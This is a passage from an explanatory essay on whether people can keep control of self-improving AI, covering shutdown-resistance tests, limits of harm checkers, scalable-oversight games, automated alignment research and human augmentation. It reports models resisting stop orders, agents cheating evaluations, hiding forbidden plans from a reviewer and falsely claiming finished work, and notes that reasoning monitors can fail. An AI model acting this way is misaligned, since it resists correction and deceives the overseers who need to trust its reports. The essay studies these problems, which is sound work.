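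Fable 5 looks like one of the least controllable models without the check and the most controllable with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stops readily, but for almost anyone. A low rate of resistance is therefore not enough for human control, because an attacker could also stop a system that obeys every stop request. A successor would have to inherit both the willingness to stop and a reliable way to recognise who may ask it to.

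The signature check did not remove every failure. In the developer conversations, about 61 per cent of the failures, or a little under 1 per cent of all responses, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. That rate would be tolerable in a coding assistant that people can switch off by other means, but much less so in a system that could use a single refusal to escape human control.

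### Unwanted goals, unclear instructions or faulty tests

Some of these failures are probably artefacts of the tests. In 18.5 per cent of failures in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, and it may have misunderstood the options. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench tests did not carry out the models' proposed commands, so they recorded only what a model would have done next, not whether it would have kept resisting its operator. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside AI judges recognised the tests made from real developer conversations less easily than the other tests.

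Unclear instructions explain more of the models' resistance to being stopped. Grok 4's resistance almost disappeared when its instructions made the order of priorities explicit, and most models complied more often when they could verify who was asking. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for continuing was that the request to stop looked suspicious. A model that ignores an unverified order to abandon its work may be doing what its operator would want.

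Other models knew the request was genuine and still did not stop. Some of them said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a budget warning with an instruction to terminate immediately, but treated it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The theory of instrumental goals predicts this behavior, which does not require any wish to survive.

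The six kinds of request offer a rough way to separate the two motives. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake should resist whatever the reason for stopping, while one that wanted to finish its task should resist less once the task no longer matters. In all three sets of sessions, the models failed least often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is only weak evidence for the second motive, because the messages also differed in tone and urgency. The models' explanations do not settle the question either, since the reason a model states may not be what caused its behaviour.

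*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests whether a small model chooses to keep a system running or stop it, and similarly cautions that a preference for keeping it running does not show that the model has a goal of self-preservation. The paper also mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve another model, behavior that a simple survival instinct would not explain.

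The evidence on whether models protect their goals is thinner. When Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires in 2023, larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their current goals, and models with more training from human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model would act. Wang and colleagues cite later work by Greenblatt and others as evidence that a model can appear aligned in tests and pursue different objectives elsewhere. A self-modifying system that did this could pass an inspection after every change while keeping a goal that nobody had approved.

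Agents have also exceeded their authority on real computer systems, as in the recent hacking incidents that Conitzer mentions. Such an incident shows that an agent went beyond its task, but not whether it had an unwanted goal or misread what its instructions allowed.

Why a machine disobeys an order to stop makes no immediate difference to the person trying to stop it, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a more capable machine would do. Clearer instructions and better signatures would fix a misunderstanding, and greater intelligence might too. They would not fix a system that understood the order but put its task first, and greater intelligence would make such a system harder to stop. Current models fail for a mixture of these reasons, so their failure rates cannot simply be projected onto a superintelligence.

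The self-modification experiments are easier to interpret because selection for good performance was enough to weaken the safeguards, and the agents showed no sign of wanting to be rid of them. De Garis expected something like this from machines that experiment on themselves, but he imagined random mutations, whereas these agents mostly made deliberate and useful changes.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* calls it an open question whether a system could keep itself safe through many such changes without human input. In the experiments where safety recovered, people had supplied a correct first version, a test the system could not edit, or a warning about its own memories. They could do so because they still understood the programs well enough to know what a safe one looked like.

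## Can people check a design they could not have produced?

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding it, as in sudoku. If the same is true of chips and AI systems, people could let a more intelligent machine design its own successor and still reject the dangerous designs. The argument's fourth premise is that people can't do this, and some computer scientists say they can prove that no method of checking will ever be good enough.

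### A checker for every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives a proof that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. The proof builds on Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, which showed that no program can always tell whether another program will halt, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

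The proof shows that a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting checker:

1. Suppose somebody has written a harm checker. For any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly says whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T whose halting is in doubt. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
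3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the harm checker without running it. If the checker says "harmful", T halts. If it says "harmless", T never halts.
5. The checker could do this for every T, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

For example, T could go through the even numbers above 2 and halt if it found one that was not the sum of two primes. By determining whether HaltHarm was dangerous, the checker would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have spent more than 250 years trying to prove.

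To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no program can always decide correctly whether to let such a machine act.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that takes any program as input and always gives a correct answer. A checker that can also answer "cannot tell" avoids the contradiction. It would give that answer about many programs, including HaltHarm with the Goldbach search, and people could refuse to run them. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Refusing to run every uncertain program would keep people safe, but it would not meet this definition because it would also block many harmless programs.

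The proof also has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but they say computability theory cannot settle this.

One example from Alfonseca and colleagues, the busy beaver, shows how much people can prove without a general method. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states were unresolved because nobody had proved that they never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state program and confirmed that the record holder found in 1989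 is the busy beaver. Six-state programs are far harder to settle, and the record holder in 2016 wrote a number of symbols that has more than 18,000 digits.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be unpredictable. But an inspector doesn't have to predict everything a machine will do. To approve an off-switch, for example, the inspector only needs to know that the machine stops when someone presses it.

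### Programs built to be checkable

People could also require AI systems to have designs that are easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this for superintelligence. They say formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty needs powerful sensors and an unrestricted programming language. Their proof does not support this claim about what a useful machine needs.

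In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, and conclude that people should stop building arbitrary ones. They would start with a few components that provably have a desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, all with that property.

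One proposal would require every system to be certain to halt. An ordinary neural network already meets this condition each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If every run ends, people could in principle try every possible input and judge every output. This is infeasible in practice, because an input of only 300 bits, or less than 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

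Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it. A separate program, the judge, would replace any output it rejected with a harmless one. Every final output would then satisfy the judge, but somebody would still have to write a judge that can detect harm, which was also the problem with Del Monte's Asimov chips. They set this problem aside and say that halting makes it possible to check alignment but does not produce it.

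A guarantee of halting is also easy to lose. An AI agent runs a language model repeatedly, using each output to decide what to do next, and this loop may never end even though each run of the model does. A counter that the agent cannot alter would guarantee that it stops after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward, but this would only give the agent a reason to stop.

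The counter, like a rule built into a chip, would not cover a successor, so people would have to check that each successor had its own counter before running it. Whether a particular design has a counter is at least a precise question, and engineers already answer similar questions about chips.

### Proving that a chip matches its specification

In formal verification, engineers write a chip's specification in mathematical language, and software tries to prove that the circuit meets it for every possible input. Testing cannot cover every input. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs per second would need about 10²² years. A proof covers all of them because it follows from the circuit's structure, regardless of who designed the circuit or how they thought of it.

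In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a table in the circuit was missing entries, which Intel's tests had not revealed. The error cost Intel $475 million and led it to later use formal verification much more for arithmetic. Proofs about a whole processor are much harder, so engineers usually prove the most critical parts correct and test the rest.

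Formal verification proves that a design matches its specification, but not that the specification is right. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, so the program still gets the right answer. In 2018 researchers revealed an attack called Spectre, which makes a processor work on secret data and then recovers the data from small differences in timing. The specifications defined the results that instructions must produce, but not what their timing might reveal, so a processor could satisfy its specification and still leak passwords. Engineers had been building such processors for about two decades.

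A superintelligence that designed chips could get around a proof by exploiting something the specification left out. After people learned about the Spectre attack, they could add a rule about timing, but they cannot add one for a physical effect or method of attack that no human has thought of.

Proofs are more promising for a narrow safeguard, such as the operating licence that Petrie and colleagues propose. "The chip never calculates after its licence expires" is a statement about circuits, and engineers could try to prove it without understanding why the rest of the design is so fast. They would need the complete logic description and proof-checking software that the AI system could not alter. They would also have to make sure the factory built the design they had checked.

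### A circuit that its maker could not fully explain

A proof about a chip applies to a simplified description of it, in which every signal is 0 or 1 and affects other parts only through the wires. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that didn't fit this description.

Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used 100 logic blocks in a corner of a reconfigurable chip, and gave the circuit no clock to measure time with. A computer generated random configuration files, loaded each onto the chip and measured how well the resulting circuit distinguished the tones. It then kept the best files, combined and mutated them, and repeated the process for several thousand generations. The final circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

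Thompson found that the circuit needed only about a third of the blocks. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. Evolution had apparently used physical properties of that piece of silicon which the digital description leaves out. The circuit also performed worse in another part of the chip and at temperatures far from those at which it had evolved. Thompson and a colleague later explained much, but not all, of how it worked.

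Thompson's circuit was a real but tiny and harmless example of what de Garis expected from evolved hardware. Tests easily confirmed that the circuit could distinguish the tones, but they did not show that it would do worse elsewhere on the chip. A proof based on the configuration file would not have accounted for the effects that made the circuit work.

Chip companies avoid such circuits by following strict design rules. They use clocks to keep signals in step and leave enough margin for the same design to work on millions of slightly different chips. The AI-designed processors of 2026 went through ordinary design tools that apply these rules. People could require a superintelligence to follow the same rules and reject any design that broke them. They would lose some performance, but the design would stay closer to the description that their proofs cover.

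### Weaker systems watching stronger ones

No specification covers everything people want from an AI system, so people also have to judge its behaviour. Researchers hope people can use weaker AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones, an approach called scalable oversight.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this works. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop a deceiver. They rated the models with Elo, a chess rating system in which a player 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the deceiver scored 400 points higher than the overseer on general ability.

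| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, the overseer fails about nine times out of ten at this gap, or slightly less often in Mafia. These figures assume that people use the best number of intermediate overseers. A trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would check a stronger one still, but every check has to succeed. If each of three checks succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the chain would succeed only about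 half the time.

The outcome also depends on whether greater intelligence helps the overseer or the deceiver more. In Debate, more capable models became better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the deceiver more than the overseer, though mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. In some tasks, extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. A superintelligence cannot beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, for example, because a competent player can always force a draw. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend forms of oversight in which extra intelligence helps the overseer but gives the deceiver little advantage.

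The percentages are not forecasts for a superintelligence, because they come from extending trends in simple games played by older models that researchers told to deceive. A model that plays an escaping AI in a story might be unable to escape from a real computer. Real overseers can also use logs, locks and repeated inspections. But the estimated success rates fall further as the gap widens, and a superintelligence might be much more than 400 points ahead.

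Engels and colleagues also show how repeated risks add up. If each new generation had a 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping control, the chance that people were still in control would fall below half after about seven generations. That would take about 14 years if a new generation arrived every two years, but only seven months if one arrived every month.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full ability. On small open models, human researchers scored 0.23 and the Claude agents 0.97, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared in production. The experiment also covers only the problem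 of a poor teacher, whereas an overseer may have to deal with a system that is trying to mislead it.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

If people cannot keep up with AI systems, they could ask other AI systems to find and repair the faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. They tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes and continued for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the methods, including on a test the agents never saw, and rejected any that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

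For all ten problems, the leading method raised the model's score on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

The comparison with people was not entirely fair. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and envisage people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods, and people then refining those methods.

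In another experiment, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a test of all ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a far more intelligent machine.

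Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. Some agents created training data that imitated the tests, and others tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. The researchers did not report any of these attempts as a successful method. But the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating they caught, and they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

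### Mistakes that look like good research

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think relying on AI for alignment research could end in disaster even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues imagine each generation of AI agents helping to decide whether the next is safe to use. People might trust a convincing but wrong assessment and release a dangerous system.

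Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear answers, such as proving a theorem, from those that depend on judgement. Much alignment research depends on judgement. Researchers cannot safely give a superintelligence the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to study weaker models and artificial situations and judge how well the results apply to the real system. If human judges are often wrong about such questions, training an AI system to win their approval will not make its answers correct.

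They expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not look for. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If AI systems produced a large amount of research, people would also have less time to review each result, and they might be unable to understand some of the arguments.

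Studies that are each done correctly can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose ten studies each find a system safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and people may not know which ones.

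Scientists make mistakes, but later experiments usually expose them. Physicists wrongly believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and their mistake killed no one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because the first sign of it could be a powerful system that has already escaped control.

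They cite simpler failures rather than direct evidence of an automated safety assessment that fooled its reviewers. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage nobody would have with an open research question.

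The results of Chen and colleagues are compatible with this criticism. The team deliberately chose problems that public tests can measure, and cites Bowkis and colleagues in warning that the results may not apply to research that is harder to judge. Their agents can reduce a fault once somebody has found a way to measure it, but cannot establish that the list of ten faults is complete or that a good score will still mean anything for a superintelligence. The team also found that improving a model's score on one test alone did not lead to a general improvement, so people need several good tests for every fault.

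Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to address the problem. People could divide a difficult judgement into easier ones, or train AI systems on questions with known answers and see whether their judgement carries over to harder ones. But existing methods of dividing up a judgement do not handle shared assumptions well, and people can confirm that an agent judges the harder questions well only if they can already check its answers. Conitzer thinks that some automated alignment research would be better than none if people start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

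### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and much of today's supervision depends on people or other AI systems reading it. Chen and colleagues used this text to look for cheating. One agent that was looking for a way to use a forbidden kind of training data wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A reviewer who saw only the finished method might have accepted that defence.

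This advantage may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning had become less reliable. Written reasoning was never a complete record of what happens inside a model. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, they may teach it to leave out the incriminating parts.

A superintelligence might also reason in ways that people could not read. Conitzer quotes a story by Yudkowsky and Soares in which an AI system's thoughts "end up in something of a different language", with concepts that people do not have. A monitor looking for dangerous thoughts would not recognise any. The story is fiction, but OpenAI's report is a reason not to base control of future systems on a method that works only while models write their plans in plain language.

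### Approving what nobody can follow

Bowkis and colleagues expect that by the later stages of automated research, people will act like a funding body, judging reports and deciding where the money goes. They would still have some control, since they could stop any design if the system obeyed their refusals. But if they could not follow the designs, they would not know which ones to stop.

People already approve many things they do not understand. Airline passengers cannot check an engine, and the official who certifies it may not be able to design one. But other engineers can examine it, and accidents show where the inspectors went wrong. Regulators also set numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues mention an American standard that requires a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for a superintelligence.

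Whether people stay in control therefore depends largely on what they do when they cannot tell whether a design is safe. If they approve every design in which they find no fault, a system can get a design approved by making it too complicated for them to fault. The system has to produce something they can check if they instead reject every design without a convincing case for its safety. It might have to use a slower circuit, divide the chip into simpler parts or supply a proof that independent software can verify. People would not need to be able to invent the design, but they would need to understand what the proof established and what it left out.

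Under the cautious rule, people would reject many designs that were safe and much better than their own. A company or country with a looser rule could move ahead, which would put pressure on everyone else to relax theirs. The rule also works only while the system depends on people to make its hardware.

People could at least test how well their reviewers find faults. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. A company could do the same with chip designs and count how many of the planted faults its reviewers caught. If they missed most of them, the company would know not to trust their approval. But even reviewers who caught every planted fault might miss one that no person could have thought of planting.

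## Could augmented humans keep pace and stay in charge?

The argument's fifth premise is that people can't raise their understanding to match the designs they would have to judge. Its critics reply that whatever lets machines improve themselves will let people improve themselves too. A faster chip can go into a brain implant as well as a data centre, and an AI system that can redesign its own circuits could also help doctors improve the human brain. If people took up each advance as it came, they would never have to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

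### Joining the machines

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called this route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than building a superhuman AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems of making an intelligent being, so engineers could improve a working mind before they fully understood it. He used the term broadly enough that a scientist with a good computer in 1993 was already a modest example, and he thought the two together could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested letting human-computer teams compete at chess, and giving the growing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural circuits.

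In September 2001, The Independent reported that the physicist Stephen Hawking wanted people to be genetically engineered so that computers would not overtake them. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained his original words, which put brain implants first and genetics second. Hawking considered genetic engineering slow because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would become about 4,000 times as powerful before the first altered child grew up. He therefore wanted scientists to link brains directly to computers, so that computers would strengthen human minds instead of competing with them. He also told Highfield (2001) this in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*.

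The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known supporters of augmentation, agreed with Hawking about connecting brains to computers. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) proposed sending tiny robots into the brain, where they would communicate wirelessly with neurons and add trillions of new connections. But he expected this to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until around the middle of the century. By then, he expected almost all the thinking in a combined mind to happen in its artificial part, and the biological part to be "pretty trivial".

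Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly to help humans keep pace with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that people need a fast connection to the brain to be "symbiotic with AI", because fingers are too slow. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) summarises his reasoning as a choice between merging with AI and becoming obsolete, and notes that he has left the details of the merger unclear. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario", according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026).

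The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy argues in *bci/acc* that people need a "competitive substrate", meaning physical machinery for their minds as good as the machinery AI runs on. In this scenario, people would begin with glasses that record what they see and devices that send a message when the wearer thinks it. Consumers would want faster versions, and some would accept implants to get them. The electronic part of each person's mind could have over 100 times the storage and computing power of the brain, and it would do more of the thinking as the connection between the two improved. Eventually people would discard the biological part.

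In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, McConaghy prefers augmenting humans to slowing AI down because he thinks a slowdown would fail if even one country or company carried on. He also doubts that people can align a machine a thousand times more intelligent than they are. His plan starts with human intelligence and increases it, so nobody has to give human values to an alien mind.

### The debate at EXTRO-5

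Supporters of human enhancement disagreed about whether people could keep up with machines. They debated it in 2001 at EXTRO-5, a conference of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, defended gradual augmentation, in which people would improve themselves alongside their machines. Peter Voss, an AI developer, replied that machines are easier than people to experiment on, copy and upgrade.

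Sandberg's route begins with minds that already work and mostly care about other people. Small steps would also give people time to notice harm before they went further. Voss does not dispute these advantages but focuses on how many improvements each kind of mind can try in a given time, because small differences in that rate compound quickly. Suppose every successful change raises ability by 5 per cent. A machine that adopts one change a month would be about 350 times as capable after ten years. A person who adopts one every two years, after surgery and a medical trial, would be 28 per cent more capable. The numbers are only illustrative, but the person would fall far behind even though both could improve themselves without limit.

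To equal machines, augmented humans would therefore have to match them in several ways, most obviously speed. Kurzweil estimated that electronic circuits run at 100 million times the speed of the connections between neurons. An implant can give a person access to fast circuits, but it does not make the neurons fire faster. Genetic changes might produce better neurons, but those neurons would still be living cells that signal with chemicals.

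Copying gives AI a larger advantage. A company that has trained an AI to be an excellent engineer can run as many copies as its computers allow, all starting with the same knowledge. A person takes decades to train and cannot pass on a skill by transferring a file. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the blogger niplav, suggests that implants might one day let one person send another a whole mental model of a subject. That would help people catch up in sharing knowledge, but it would not increase the number of people.

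Added memory brings people closest to matching machines. They already carry phones that hold more text than they could read in a lifetime. Erler and Müller distinguish a true enhancement, which changes how a person's mind works, from a tool such as a calculator, which does the work instead. A perfect record of everything a person has seen is mostly a tool in this sense. It helps them look up a fact but not hold twenty parts of a chip design in mind at once. People would need a larger working memory to do that, and niplav imagines implants raising it from about seven items to eleven.

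People are much less able than AI systems to redesign the hardware they think with. An AI system can move to a new type of chip if somebody makes the chip and adapts the software, but a person cannot move to a new type of brain, and the skull limits how much can be added inside it. Some researchers propose attaching brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, but these would add more neurons of the same kind.

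Voss's point about experiments may be the most important. Developers can copy an AI system, change the copy, test it and delete it if it gets worse, but surgeons can't test an implant on a copy of the patient. Erler and Müller list bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage among the risks of implants. Support for an implant also depends on its maker staying in business. Zheng and Meister report that the main companies behind one type of artificial retina went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned devices in their eyes.

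Whole-brain emulation would remove most of these differences. An emulated person would be software, so an operator could copy them, run them faster, add memory, or restore an earlier version after a failed experiment. The claim that people can have the same powers as machines is therefore most plausible for emulated people.

### Implants, genes and copied brains in 2026

None of the three main kinds of augmentation has yet made a healthy person much more intelligent. Today's brain implants are mainly medical devices. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) is enthusiastic about combining them with AI, but concentrates on restoring speech to people who cannot speak and control of their surroundings to people who cannot move. Zheng and Meister cite an implant from 2021 that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, and one from 2023 that turned attempted speech into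 text at 62 words a minute. A good typist manages 120 words a minute, about twice the speed of the speech implant and almost seven times that of the handwriting implant. Newer implants may be faster.

These devices can change a patient's life, and a paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought can do something that healthy people cannot. Erler and Müller count this as both therapy and enhancement. But moving a cursor this way does not help the person understand a problem that was too hard before. Consumer headbands marketed as improving attention are less impressive, since researchers have questioned whether they measure brain activity reliably.

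Genetic enhancement has made even less progress towards this goal. Some companies offer to rank embryos by genes associated with intelligence, but parents can choose only among the embryos they have, so the expected gains are small. Editing many genes at once could in principle do more, but nobody knows exactly which combination would work, and a mistake could harm a child who had not agreed to the experiment. The forum discussion *We have to Upgrade* points out that many of the genes behind differences in mental ability act while the brain is developing, so adults would have little to gain.

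Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how each neuron responds. The main obstacle is measuring about 100 trillion connections without missing something that matters. Storing the data would be easier, since Zheng and Meister calculate that 50 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard disks, would be enough to record the strength of every connection in a human brain.

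One proposal, *research direction: be the agi you want to see in the world*, would avoid scanning the brain all at once. Electrodes would connect the brain to an artificial neural network, which would learn to predict the brain's activity and then write activity back into it. Over time, the network might take over more of the person's thinking. Its authors say they are not neuroscientists and call the idea highly speculative. Nobody has shown that a person's mind would survive the process.

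### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister argue that people do not think much faster than they can type or speak, as Musk's case for implants assumes they do. They measure human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist presses about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The typist slows sharply when copying random letters.

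People are about as slow when they only have to take information in, so slow fingers cannot be the whole explanation. Some competitors look at a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor has to absorb about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected results like these from almost a century of research.

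| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The eyes take in about a billion bits a second, and nobody can fully explain why so little of this affects what people do. Zheng and Meister suspect that people feel their thoughts are richer than they can express because they could think of any one of many things next. In practice, people think of these things one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would connect Musk's brain to a computer at about 10 bits a second, and say that he might as well use a telephone.

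Critics think the estimate leaves too much out. Long before Zheng and Meister published it, *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) argued that standard laboratory tests of movement underestimate what the body can express because they ignore most of its 640 muscles. Paradromics, a brain-implant company, similarly objects that even a simple sentence requires the speaker to coordinate over 100 muscles and watch the listener's reaction. The company has a commercial interest in high-speed connections, but its objection is reasonable. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so they treat the exact force of a keystroke as noise. This works for typing but might miss most of what a pianist does.

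*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed set of controls, so they cannot show what somebody might do after years with a new kind of connection. But it also warns that adding electrodes may not make people any faster at the decisions that matter, because a connection can carry more signals from the brain without the person having more to communicate. *We have to Upgrade* likewise says the main limit is how fast people think.

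At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 25 years without sleep to take in one gigabyte of information about a new chip. At 50 bits a second it would still take about five years, so the exact rate matters less than the size of the gap. In practice, software would summarise the design and the person would consider the summary. The person's safety would then depend on whether the summary was accurate, which a faster implant would not guarantee.

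Some kinds of control are possible even over a slow connection. A person can send a "stop" command, which takes only one bit, by pressing a button, but it is hard to know when to send it.

### The slow part of a fast pair

An augmented person who keeps a biological brain works as a pair with a machine, and Amdahl's law applies to the pair as it does to chip production. Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours and 5 per cent of it has to pass through the brain at its old speed. Even if the machine does the other 95 hours of work instantly, the task still takes five hours, so the pair can never be more than 20 times faster than the person alone. An AI system that did the whole task a million times faster than the person would finish in about a third of a second.

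The table shows how many times faster than an unaided person the pair would be.

| Share of the task that passes through the brain | Machine does the rest 10 times faster | Machine does the rest 100 times faster | Machine does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Better electronics soon make little difference unless the brain also does less of the work. For a person and machine together to finish a 100-hour task 1,000 times faster, the person's part would have to take six minutes or less. The person could still make the most important decisions in that time, but would have to rely on the machine to identify them.

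Yampolskiy also argues that the human in such a pair becomes the bottleneck. A commentary in The Conversation made a similar prediction about Musk's plan. People would at first help the machine with tasks it did badly, such as decisions that depend on context, but there would be less reason to include them as the machine improved.

Chess offers a small test of the mixed human-computer teams that Vinge proposed, and their advantage over computers alone was temporary. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of the tournaments held for such teams, against teams that included grandmasters. At that time, a person who knew when to trust each program could add a great deal. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds little and can do harm by overruling them. Chess is much simpler than designing a society or even a chip, so people may remain useful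 for longer elsewhere.

A one-off improvement in people also helps only for a limited time. As niplav observes, an implant that makes people twice as good at supervising AI loses its advantage once the AI becomes twice as capable. If machines doubled in ability every year, an implant that made people ten times as capable would keep them level for a little over three years. They would then need another tenfold improvement, and a further one every three years or so.

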